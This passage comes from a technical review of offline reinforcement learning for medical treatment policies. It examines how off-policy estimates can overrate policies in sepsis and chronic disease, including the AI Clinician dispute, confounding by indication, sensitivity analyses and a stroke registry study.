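None of the five studies in the first table compared the learned policy with a simple guideline rule. This matters most for the Singapore study, whose system already used guidelines to filter the drugs the policy could choose. Visits that agreed with the policy therefore also followed the guidelines, which could explain their better outcomes even if the reinforcement learning added nothing. Testing the filter with a random or fixed choice among the permitted drugs would have separated its effect from that of the reinforcement learning.

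Simple rules are natural comparators for the policies in the other studies too. Duramax's state is a cardiovascular risk score, and Zhou and colleagues note that guidelines already recommend such scores for choosing whom to treat, so the policy could be compared with a rule that starts a low-dose statin above a fixed level of risk. For colitis, a doctor could intensify treatment whenever calprotectin exceeds 250 μg/g, a widely used sign of hidden inflammation, and otherwise leave it unchanged. A clinic could adopt either rule without any software, so a learned policy is worth its extra complexity only if it does better.

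## How far can estimates from past records be believed?

Most of the gains reported in chronic disease are estimates that nobody has compared with what happens when doctors follow the policy. The sharpest dispute over such an estimate has been in intensive care, and much of the work on testing the estimators has focused on sepsis.

### The AI Clinician and the policy of giving no drugs

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, derived a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors. They assigned each four-hour period of a patient's stay to one of 750 states, divided the doses into 25 combinations and used policy iteration to find the best action in each state. The reward was 100 points for survival to 90 days and minus 100 for death. They repeated the process 500 times, estimated each policy's value with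 weighted importance sampling and kept the policy with the highest estimate, which was far above the estimate for the clinicians.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed in the published results that a policy of never giving either drug also scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 repetitions. Few doctors would believe that such a policy is better, so the fault probably lay in the model or the estimator.

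An invented example shows how weighted importance sampling can overestimate a policy's survival rate. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 700 are moderately ill, and 95% of them survive with or without drugs. The other 300 are severely ill, and 50% survive with drugs but only 20% without. Doctors give drugs to all 300, so overall survival is 81.5%. Under a policy of never giving drugs, it would be 72.5%. But the only patients whose care matches that policy are moderately ill, so weighted importance sampling estimates its survival rate at 95%.

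Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. If it departs from the doctors' decisions in the hardest cases, deaths in those cases lower the doctors' estimated performance but hardly affect the policy's. This criticism is fair when almost no severely ill patients received the treatment the policy recommends. It doesn't apply to importance sampling in general, because the weights correct the imbalance when enough of these patients did receive that treatment.

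They also rebuilt the system using records from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. The best learned policy scored 40, which corresponds to a mortality of about 30%, compared with 40% under the doctors. Yet for one patient, this policy recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

The original team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They accepted that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that their policy benefits from this, since it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They objected, reasonably, that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model on a small part of the data, and that a single patient's case proves nothing. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action.

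That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because stays lasted 14.4 steps on average. Even if doctors chose the recommended dose half the time at each step, only one patient in 16,384 would receive it at all 14 steps. The second piece of evidence is that the team's model predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, close to the true 22.5%. This checks the model only on the care that patients actually received. The reply also doesn't explain why an estimator that overrates one policy so badly should be trusted on another. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their confidence interval might be biased, and they insisted on prospective testing before any clinical use.

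### When random doses beat the doctors

The no-drug result suggests that an easy way to test any estimator is to run it on policies nobody would want. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Position*, using the same kind of sepsis records. They compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients, with three rewards and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Five of the policies were naive, including random doses, no drugs and the maximum dose for everyone. One imitated the clinicians, and four came from offline reinforcement learning.

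The results below use a reward based on an early-warning score for vital signs, with a further penalty for death. Scores closer to zero are better. Agreement is an F1 score, where 1 means a perfect match with the clinicians' choices.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (observed) | −4.39 | −4.39 | |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
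| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.20 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 | 0.34 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 | 0.23 |

Random doses score better than the clinicians and three of the four learned policies under weighted importance sampling. The doubly robust estimates are even less believable, because every policy scores far better than the clinicians and giving everyone the maximum dose comes second only to DQN. A score of −0.19 would require nearly normal vital signs throughout the stay, which no dosing rule could achieve in patients with sepsis. BCQ and the no-drug policy have identical scores in the first column, perhaps because the same few patients carry most of the weight in both.

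Luo and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the model of the clinician policy. Importance sampling gives the most weight to patients whose treatment had a low predicted probability, which is where the model's errors tend to be largest. Raghu and colleagues had found that badly calibrated models make estimates inaccurate, but recalibration did not solve the problem for Luo and colleagues. It moved more probabilities close to 0 or 1 and increased the largest weights, and some naive policies still scored higher than the clinicians. Correcting the probabilities also doesn't make up for a lack of patients who received the treatment.

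The choice of reward also changed which method did best. DQN did best most often with the early-warning reward, and CQL with a reward for survival alone. With a reward based on organ failure, imitating the clinicians did best more often than any learned policy. Luo and colleagues still see promise in reinforcement learning for particular groups. In one group of patients who recovered quickly but had unstable readings, CQL scored −1.90 and the clinicians −3.41. This is weak support because it relies on the same estimators that had favoured random doses, and a good result in one of twelve subgroups is not surprising.

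### Tests against a known truth

Sepsis records can show that an estimate is absurd, but not what the correct value is. Researchers can find that value in a simulator by running each policy and counting the rewards. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) built *EpiCare*, a simulator of long-term care. Its patients move between hidden disease states, and the program receives only their symptoms and chooses among 16 treatments. The aim is remission without adverse events.

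For each of eight invented diseases, the team simulated a sequentially randomised trial with 131,072 patients. They trained five recent offline methods, DQN and behaviour cloning on the data, and ran every policy on 1,000 new patients to find its true value. They then used five estimators to estimate that value from another 131,072 records from the trial. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of these estimates in points. For scale, on the first disease behaviour cloning scored 24 points per patient and CQL scored 79.

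| Estimator | Behaviour cloning | AWAC | EDAC | TD3+BC | IQL | DQN | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 2.3 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 81.0 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weighted | 2.3 | 4.3 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision | 2.3 | 4.4 | 35.6 | 112.8 | 38.3 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision | 6.7 | 8.4 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 30.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Regression on returns | 12.3 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 93.5 | 106.4 |

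The estimates were good only for behaviour cloning and AWAC, the two policies most likely to choose what the recorded policy chose. The values of the policies that most improved on the recorded care were much harder to estimate. Weighted importance sampling gave the best estimates for DQN and CQL, with errors of about 11 points. These estimates are accurate enough to show that CQL beats behaviour cloning on the first disease, but not to distinguish CQL from DQN, which earned 77. Per-decision weighting, which should reduce noise, matched ordinary importance sampling for behaviour cloning and did slightly or much worse for the other six policies.

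These conditions were more favorable than those in a clinic. Treatment depended only on recorded information and chance, so unrecorded reasons for treatment could not bias the results, and few real studies have so many patients. Hargrave and colleagues therefore expect the methods to perform worse in real applications. However, they did not test FQE or a doubly robust estimator, and their regression method is much simpler than FQE. Their conclusion that current methods cannot reliably estimate the value of medical policies is well supported for importance sampling but goes beyond the evidence for other methods.

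The source of the records also mattered in these experiments. On the first disease, DQN's true value was 77 when it learned from a randomised trial but −60 when it learned from simulated standard care. CQL's fell only from 79 to 54, which was still better than standard care. Most health records resemble the simulated standard care, because doctors repeat what they think works. The estimators also misjudged the value of policies like DQN's, so a team working from such records could adopt a harmful policy without warning.

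### Ranking is easier than valuing

Defenders of off-policy evaluation reasonably reply that an estimate can be useful without being accurate. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the role of off-policy evaluation as screening out unsafe or ineffective models before deployment. Screening only requires estimates that rank the policies roughly correctly.

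Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a sepsis simulator with eight treatment combinations. They trained 96 policies that differed in network size, learning rate and length of training, then compared the estimated ranking of the policies with the true one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Basis for ranking | Rank correlation with true value |
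|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation in a learned model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The learner's own Q-values | below 0.3 |

The learned model is the best example of the defenders' point. It wrongly scored almost every policy close to zero but still ranked them fairly well. The learner's own Q-values failed to rank the policies, and in the stroke registry that Rhee studied they were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. The doubly robust method ranked policies worse than either of the methods it combines. Choosing the policy it ranked highest sometimes lost more than 0.5 points on a scale from −1 to 1.

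Every method produced a good shortlist. The five policies with the highest estimates nearly always included one as good as the best of the 96. Tang and Wiens recommend narrowing the candidates with weighted importance sampling, which is quick to compute, and then evaluating those that remain with FQE. When the first step kept 24 policies, this procedure selected better policies than FQE alone and took less computation.

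Tang and Wiens acknowledge that the setting was favourable. The simulated doctors chose treatments completely at random, so every treatment was common in every state, and each dataset had 10,000 patients. The candidates also ranged from networks trained for one round to networks trained for 32, so some were probably much worse than others and easy to rank. Choosing between three well-tuned policies would be harder.

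Even a perfect ranking of learned policies would not show that the best one beats the doctors. If an estimator errs by the same amount for every policy, the error cancels when the policies are compared with each other. The full error remains when a policy is compared with the doctors, because their value is the average of recorded outcomes and doesn't come from the estimator. This may be why every policy in Luo and colleagues' doubly robust results scored higher than the doctors.

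Screening is similarly limited because it can pass bad policies, as it did in sepsis with the no-drug and maximum-dose policies. This is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting a good policy, since a team can train another. It is therefore reasonable to drop a policy because of a low estimate, but a high estimate only justifies examining the policy more closely.

### Do patients do better when doctors happen to agree?

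Several of the chronic-disease studies relied on comparing visits where the actual treatment matched the recommended one with visits where it did not. This is a form of *concordance analysis*. The results are often shown as a plot in which outcomes worsen as the gap between recommended and actual treatment grows. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, for example, reports this pattern for patients waking from general anaesthesia.

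VentPilot is an offline reinforcement learning system that recommends ventilator settings and takes account of intensive-care doctors' preferences. Lee and colleagues, who published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026, developed it with 3,002 adults and tested it on the records of 283 others at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo, after weighting to make the groups comparable. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, points out in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) that none of these patients had been assigned to care guided by VentPilot. Agreement may be more common in patients who are easier to manage.

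Differences in illness severity alone can produce a large gap in outcomes between patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations and patients whose treatment did not. Suppose ventilator settings have no effect. Of 200 patients, half have a mild illness and average 22 ventilator-free days, and half have a severe illness and average 10. Doctors' settings match the policy's recommendations for 80 of the mild cases but only 30 of the severe ones, because doctors tend to use standard settings for mild cases and unusual settings for severe ones. The matched patients then average 18.7 ventilator-free days and the others 12.7, a six-day gap due entirely to severity.

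Weighting removes this gap if the records show which patients were severely ill, but not if a doctor changed a setting because of something poorly recorded, such as how hard the patient was working to breathe. VentPilot's result appeared in two hospitals, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but doctors in both may depart from standard settings for the same reasons.

Plots based on dose are even easier to misread. If a policy recommends no vasopressor for anyone, the gap between recommended and actual treatment is the dose the patient received. The sickest patients receive the highest doses and die most often, so mortality rises with the gap and the no-drug policy looks excellent. A team that publishes such a plot should also draw it for a no-drug policy and a random-dose policy. If those curves look similar to the learned policy's curve, the plot is not evidence for the learned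 policy.

Concordance analysis is also least informative about decisions where the policy disagrees with the doctors. These are the only decisions where the policy would change care, and the patients did not receive what it recommended. Lee and colleagues separately estimated VentPilot's value with FQE and found that it favoured VentPilot over the clinicians. That estimate is in units of the study's reward, so it does not confirm the 5.0 days, and it depends on the same records.

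### Which checks expose a worthless estimate?

The most informative check is to apply the estimator to policies whose value is known or obvious. A model that imitates the clinicians should score close to what the clinicians achieved. Random doses, no drugs and maximum doses should score lower, at least in a disease where treatment is known to work. An estimator that fails either test can't be trusted to show whether a new policy beats the clinicians. Passing is weaker evidence, because estimating the clinicians' own value doesn't require predicting what would have happened under different treatment. An estimator can reproduce that value perfectly and still be wrong about a new policy because of binning or unrecorded reasons for treatment.

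How the weights are spread across patients also matters. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports this in unusual detail for 500 held-out patients. For a random policy, one patient carried 99% of the total weight. For an unmodified language model, the effective sample size was 2.1, even after a cap had altered 89% of the ratios at individual steps. A model fitted to the clinicians' own doses had an effective sample size of only 2.5, so the weight can fall on very few patients even when a policy is meant to follow usual care.

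Whether an effective sample size is large enough depends on the gain a study reports. If mortality is about 20%, an estimate needs roughly 380 effective patients for a 95% margin of error of 4 percentage points. With 2.5 effective patients, the margin is about 50 points, so a weighted estimate of a 4-point gain is too imprecise to be useful, however many patients the database holds.

A large effective sample size does not prove that an estimate is reliable. Dutta, Liu and Tang argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that researchers read too much into the number, which is a practical approximation, and that a diagnostic should reflect the actual error of the estimator in use. The formula contains only the weights, so it gives the same result whether patients' outcomes are nearly identical or very different. It also gives little information about the accuracy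 of FQE, which learns from single visits rather than whole matching records. The sepsis study fairly makes this point in defence of its own estimates, but with an effective sample size of 2, importance sampling cannot provide an independent check on FQE, so the reliability of those estimates depends entirely on the fitted model.

Comparing estimators can also reveal unreliable estimates. Rhee required the FQE and doubly robust estimates of a policy's improvement to lie within 0.02 of each other. With the original reward, they differed by 0.055, and the largest patient weight was about $10^{15}$ before clipping. With a reward adjusted for confounding, they differed by 0.007 and passed. Passing this test is less informative than failing it, because a doubly robust estimate usually starts from an FQE model, and heavy clipping leaves the weights little power to correct that model's errors.

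The sepsis study computed its bootstrap confidence intervals without refitting the models in each resample, so the intervals leave out part of the uncertainty. It also helps to repeat the analysis with another reasonable model of the clinicians' decisions, another cap on the weights and another estimator. If the policy looks better than the doctors in some of these analyses and worse in others, the records are not enough to tell which is better.

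## Can unrecorded reasons for treatment make a poor policy look good?

Repeating an analysis with other weights and estimators cannot expose an error that they all share. Doctors' unrecorded reasons for treatment are a common source of such errors. *Confounding by indication* is the bias that arises when the reasons for a treatment also affect the outcome.

### How a useful drug can look harmful

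Suppose 1,000 patients have mild disease and 1,000 have severe disease. A drug cuts the risk of complications from 10% to 5% in mild disease and from 40% to 35% in severe disease. Doctors give it to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

| Disease | Treated patients | Complications among them | Untreated patients | Complications among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
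| Severe | 800 | 280 (35%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 290 (29%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

If the records do not include severity, the drug appears to almost double the risk of complications, and a program that learns from them will withhold it from everyone. The same records make this policy look much better than the doctors' decisions, with an estimated complication rate of 16%, compared with 22.5% (450 of 2,000 patients) under the doctors. Withholding the drug would actually raise the rate to 25%, while treating everyone would lower it to 20%.

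The usual safeguards do not help. Without severity in the data, every patient seems to have had a 50% chance of treatment, so importance sampling gives each untreated patient a weight of 2 and returns 16%. FQE gives the same estimate, and a doubly robust estimator leaves it unchanged. The effective sample size is 1,000, large enough to raise no concern. Conservative Q-learning offers little protection because doctors often chose both options. Adding a million patients would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

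A more sophisticated algorithm would fail too. In a hypothetical second clinic, all patients are equally ill, doctors prescribe at random, and the drug raises the complication rate from 16% to 29%. If neither clinic records severity, the two produce identical data even though they need opposite policies.

Adjusting for an imperfect measure of severity removes only part of the bias. Suppose a blood test is high in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and is linked to treatment and outcome only through severity. After adjustment for the test, the estimated complication rate is 26.6% with the drug and 18.4% without it. The apparent harm falls from 13 percentage points to about 8, so the drug still looks harmful.

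Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that doctors act on what they see and what patients tell them, little of which reaches the record in coded form. Their example is undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, add socio-economic status, which affects access to treatment, and patients' preference for intensive or conservative care. Unrecorded factors like these can make a treatment look better than it is. If doctors keep a drug from frail patients who would do badly anyway, the patients who take it will have better outcomes for reasons unrelated to the drug.

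### How the error grows over visits

A small hidden influence at each visit can add up to a large bias. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a treatment that does nothing. Half of the patients will have a good outcome and half a bad one, whatever the doctors do, and the record does not show which patients are which. At every visit, doctors are somewhat more likely to treat the patients with a good prognosis. With $\Gamma$ for the ratio between the two groups' odds of treatment, the share of good outcomes among patients treated at all $T$ visits is

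$$\frac{\Gamma^{T/2}}{1+\Gamma^{T/2}}$$

When $\Gamma$ is 2, doctors treat the first group at 59% of visits and the second at 41%, a difference few clinics would notice. The true success rate is 50% for both always treating and never treating. But the estimated rate for always treating is 59% after one visit, 85% after five and 98% after twelve, while the estimate for never treating falls from 41% to 15% to 2% over the same numbers of visits.

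In this example, the same hidden factor acts at every visit. *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) studies hidden factors that arise afresh at each decision. It shows that, in a simple linear model, the bound on the error depends on how strongly the patient's state carries over from one visit to the next. The bound grows in proportion to the number of visits if disturbances to that state fade, with the square of that number if they persist in full, and exponentially if they amplify themselves. The strength of the confounding at each visit matters less, since the bound rises only with its logarithm.

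The problem is harder still when earlier treatment changes the hidden factor. A patient who has a frightening episode of hypoglycaemia on a sulfonylurea may later refuse insulin and skip doses, and the record may show neither. Kallus and Zhou rule this out by assuming that hidden factors either stay fixed for each patient or arise independently of the past. They admit that the assumption may appear strong, but argue that without it an analyst might have to be "exponentially conservative". The assumption is often doubtful for chronic disease, where patients learn from their own treatment.

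### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

A *sensitivity analysis* does not try to remove the bias. The analyst assumes a limit on how much hidden factors influenced treatment, then calculates the range of policy values that would be consistent with the records. Kallus and Zhou use a limit on the odds of treatment. With $u$ for the hidden factor,

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,[1-b(a\mid s,u)]}{b(a\mid s)\,/\,[1-b(a\mid s)]} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

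In the severity example, the records suggest even odds of treatment for everyone, but the true odds are 4 to 1 in severe disease and 1 to 4 in mild disease, so $\Gamma$ is 4. The correct weights for treated patients are therefore 1.25 and 5 instead of 2. An analyst who doesn't know who was severely ill can try every combination of weights between those limits that adds up to 2,000 patients. The lowest and highest results form the range:

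| $\Gamma$ | Complication rate if everyone took the drug | Complication rate if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden factor) | 29% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 24% to 36% | 13% to 20% |
| 2 | 22% to 44% | 12% to 24% |
| 4 | 18% to 56% | 10% to 40% |

The two ranges meet at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.8, so a hidden factor that raised the chance of treatment from 50% to 64% in some patients and lowered it to 36% in others could account for all the apparent harm. Namkoong and colleagues call such a threshold the *design sensitivity* of a conclusion. Their $\Gamma$ compares two patients with the same record but different hidden factors. It would be 16 in this example, so values from different methods cannot be compared.

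An analyst cannot determine the right $\Gamma$ from the records. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest using recorded factors as a guide. For example, an analyst could drop HbA1c from the model of the clinician policy and see how much the odds of treatment change. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* calls an estimate trustworthy when the resulting range is narrow. A narrow range supports that conclusion only if the chosen $\Gamma$ is large enough, because a small $\Gamma$ always gives a narrow range.

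Over many visits the range can become too wide to be useful. If the true weight could differ from the estimated one by a factor of 1.5 at each of twelve visits, the product of the weights could be wrong by a factor of about 130. Researchers have therefore added restrictions.

Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden factors affect only one decision, at a known time. This assumption may suit sepsis, where a doctor starts antibiotics with little information and the team then follows a protocol. In a simulator of sepsis care with up to five decisions, they compared policies that differed only in whether patients received antibiotics at the start. The simulated confounding had a $\Gamma$ of 5, and their method could show that antibiotics were better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A cruder bound could show this only up to 1.75.

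They also simulated children with autism who speak very little. One policy started with language therapy and added a speech device at week 12 for slow responders, and the other used the device throughout. The simulated clinicians gave the device at week 12 to children who seemed likely to benefit from it. Ordinary evaluation then rated the first policy higher even when it was worse. With a $\Gamma$ of 2, the sensitivity analysis showed that this hidden factor could explain the first policy's whole advantage. Assuming that confounding affects only one decision would be much less plausible in diabetes care, where a doctor who sees the same patient for years brings unrecorded knowledge to every visit.

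Kallus and Zhou's method allows confounding at every decision, but it requires a small number of patient states, and they have tested their bounds only on toy problems. Bruns-Smith and Zhou extend the idea to FQE and many patient measurements by replacing the average target in each regression with a pessimistic one. For a treatment that half of similar patients received, and a $\Gamma$ of 2, the pessimistic target is 75% of the ordinary average plus 25% of the average among the worst third of outcomes. Tails are hard to estimate, and in their main simulation the mean squared error rose about ninefold as $\Gamma$ went from 1 to 15, even with a correction for errors in locating the tail. Researchers are still working on tighter ranges, for example in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026).

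The *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, condenses a sensitivity analysis into one number. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

The severity example has a risk ratio of 29/16, or 1.81, and an E-value of 3.0. Severe disease exceeds that value, since it is four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones and raises the risk of complications at least fourfold. A reader might find 3.0 reassuring because a factor that triples risk sounds unusual, so an E-value is useful only when compared with the factors that doctors actually consider. It also concerns a single treatment effect, and there is no standard way to calculate it for the value of a policy over many visits.

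### Instruments and proxies

Some methods aim to recover the right answer instead of a range, but they need further assumptions. An *instrumental variable* changes which treatment patients get but has no other connection with their outcomes. Suppose two clinics serve similar patients with the drug from the severity example. One clinic prescribes it to 60% of them and the other to 40%, purely out of habit, and their complication rates are 22% and 23%. Dividing the difference in complications by the difference in prescribing gives −1/0.2, or a reduction of 5 percentage points, which is the correct answer and doesn't require the analyst to know who was severely ill.

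But if the first clinic also has better nurses, who prevent one more complication per 100 patients, the estimated benefit doubles to 10 points, because the division multiplies any such difference by five.

Rhee tried this approach on 6,458 Korean stroke patients with atrial fibrillation, using each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as the instrument. The rate strongly predicted treatment, but patients at high-rate hospitals differed from those at low-rate hospitals on 10 of 28 recorded characteristics, so Rhee rejected the result. A policy for chronic disease would need an instrument that influences treatment at visit after visit, which is harder to find.

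*Proxy* methods use recorded traces of the hidden factor. The imperfect blood test removed only part of the bias because the analyst did not know how inaccurate it was. A second trace with independent errors can make it possible to estimate that inaccuracy. *On Multiple Robustness of Proximal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) applies the idea to hidden factors that change over time, using one type of proxy linked to the treatment and another linked to the outcome. In diabetes, the hidden factor might be frailty. A request for home visits could be a treatment proxy if it influences prescribing but does not itself affect health. Falls in the previous year could be an outcome proxy if the choice of drug did not cause them.

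Earlier and later measurements of the same patient can sometimes serve as proxies, so the method suits long records. But the proxies must together reflect every hidden factor that matters. Bruns-Smith and Zhou object that nobody can verify this condition and that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the result. If home visits prevent complications, the method can give a precise but wrong answer.

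### Factors recorded in the past but unavailable at use

Researchers sometimes have data on the reasons for treatment that won't be available to the finished tool. A research database may include laboratory results, clinicians' notes or income details that a clinic can't supply in time or isn't allowed to use. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, show that deleting these variables before training, a common practice, creates confounding that researchers could have prevented with the data they had.

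Their correction keeps the variables in the model of the clinician policy and removes them only from the new policy. With $X$ for the history available at use and $H$ for the full history, the ratio at each visit becomes

$$\frac{\pi(A_t \mid X_t)}{b(A_t \mid H_t)}$$

If the database in the severity example records severity but the tool can't use it, the corrected weights for treated patients are 5 when disease is mild and 1.25 when it is severe. These weights give the true rates of 20% with the drug and 25% without it, so the tool would correctly recommend the drug to everyone. Deleting severity before calculating the weights would lead it to recommend the drug to nobody.

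A tool may still perform worse without the missing information. It doesn't in this example, because the drug helps both groups. If the drug instead raised complications in mild disease from 10% to 12%, the best policy that ignores severity would have a complication rate of 23.5%, compared with 22.5% for treating only severe cases. Kim and colleagues estimate this difference by learning two policies on half of the patients, one with the missing variables and one without, then comparing them on the other half.

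In simulations with 8,000 patients and five decisions, deleting the variables produced worse policies as confounding increased, and the confidence intervals usually missed the true value. The corrected method stayed close to a policy with full information, but in a simulator of Alzheimer's disease the correction made little difference to the learned policy. Knowing the patient's disease subtype when using the policy raised its value, while the cognitive test score and four biomarkers added almost nothing. Even when the subtype cost nothing to collect, the selection procedure chose it in only 59% of runs, so it can miss a useful variable.

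The correction still requires the past records to contain every factor that affects both treatment and outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses a harder problem, where some of these factors are missing and the policy is also applied to a different population.

### The stroke registry study

Rhee studied 44,894 stroke patients at 20 Korean hospitals to test whether confounding explained a learned policy's apparent gain. The policy chose among six drug strategies in the acute phase and again at discharge. The reward came mainly from the modified Rankin Scale three months later, which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided the score by 6 and made it negative, then subtracted 0.3 for death and added 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. Rhee trained the policy with conservative Q-learning and used fitted Q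 evaluation (FQE) to estimate its gain over the doctors' decisions.

The first estimated gain was 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee also penalized a marked worsening within 72 hours by 0.2, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Both gains are tiny, since even the larger one is only about 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale. Rhee had first compared five types of algorithm under a common reward, and none showed a clear gain.

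Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. A model predicted each patient's disability from 743 features, none of them a treatment, and explained 70% of the variation. Rhee subtracted its prediction from the actual score and did the same for early worsening:

| Outcome in the reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
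| Disability and early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Disability minus its prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Disability minus its prediction, and early worsening | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Disability and early worsening, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
| Disability at one year minus its prediction | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

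Subtracting both predictions left a gain of +0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291). Rhee attributes the original gain to "reward-embedded confounding", meaning that the reward reflected baseline prognosis as well as the effect of treatment.

The difficulty with this explanation is that baseline prognosis cannot change the true gain. A prediction made from admission data is fixed before the policy chooses anything, so removing it shifts the value of every policy by the same constant $c$:

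$$V'(\pi) - V'(b) = [V(\pi) + c] - [V(b) + c] = V(\pi) - V(b)$$

If the estimated gain changes, at least one of the estimates must be wrong, or something else must have changed as well.

Subtracting a prediction can correct confounding when the prediction uses a variable that the learner lacks. In the severity example, subtracting each group's average complication rate (9% in mild disease and 36% in severe disease) turns the drug's apparent harm of 13 percentage points into a benefit of 3.2 points. The true benefit is 5 points, so the method also removes part of the real effect. But Rhee's learner already had 421 features, including the severity of the stroke on admission, so a well-fitted FQE model would have adjusted for them without the subtraction.

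Estimation error is therefore a strong candidate explanation. The two rewards that gave −0.0065 and +0.0025 differ only in that one subtracts predicted early worsening, so any given policy has the same true gain under both. Yet the estimates differ by 0.009, almost as much as the largest three-month gain. If FQE fitted the effect of severity poorly, subtracting a good prediction would leave less of that effect to fit, and so less room for error. Confounding may well have been present in that sense, through poor adjustment for recorded severity rather than a new path through the reward.

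The analyses also differed in other ways. When Rhee subtracted predicted disability, the effective sample size rose from 0.21% of the cohort to 2.5%. Effective sample size depends on the policy, not the reward, so Rhee appears to have learned a new policy that was closer to the doctors' choices and had less room to differ from them in value. The adjusted three-month rewards also left out the separate terms for death and good recovery. The one-year comparison avoids this second problem, and its gain disappeared too.

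The predictions may also have used information from after treatment began. Rhee describes the features as available at admission, but disability at discharge and length of stay were among the variables removed to form the learner's 421 features, and the prognosis model seems to have kept them. If so, subtracting its predictions could have removed some of the benefit of early treatment along with the prognosis.

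The p-values overstate the statistical evidence for the original gains. Rhee's correction for overlapping training sets increases the standard errors by only 12%. With 15 results, the standard form of that correction multiplies the standard errors by $\sqrt{1+15\times 0.25}$, or about 2.2. The p-values would then be about 0.34 for the first gain and 0.04 for the second, without accounting for the 14 rewards that Rhee tried.

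Rhee's E-value of 18.37 for the second gain is no reassurance about hidden factors either. Rhee obtained a risk ratio by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential, a conversion that Rhee describes as non-standard. The E-value therefore measures precision more than the size of the effect. For the same gain, it is 18, 36 or 302 depending on whether Rhee treats the results as 3, 5 or 15 independent ones. A common approximation for continuous outcomes uses the gain in standard deviations instead. With the registry's standard deviation of 1.7 Rankin points, it gives an E-value of about 1.2, so a very weak hidden factor could explain the whole gain.

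Rhee rightly concludes that the study does not establish a benefit over the doctors. A separate analysis found that none of the treatments compared clearly reduced recurrent ischaemic strokes. To separate estimation error from other explanations, a team could fix one policy, predict outcomes only from admission data and change only the subtraction in the reward. Any change in the estimated gain would then be estimation error. Even if the gain stayed the same, doctors might still have had reasons for treatment that the registry never recorded.

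## What do missing measurements and irregular visits do to a policy?

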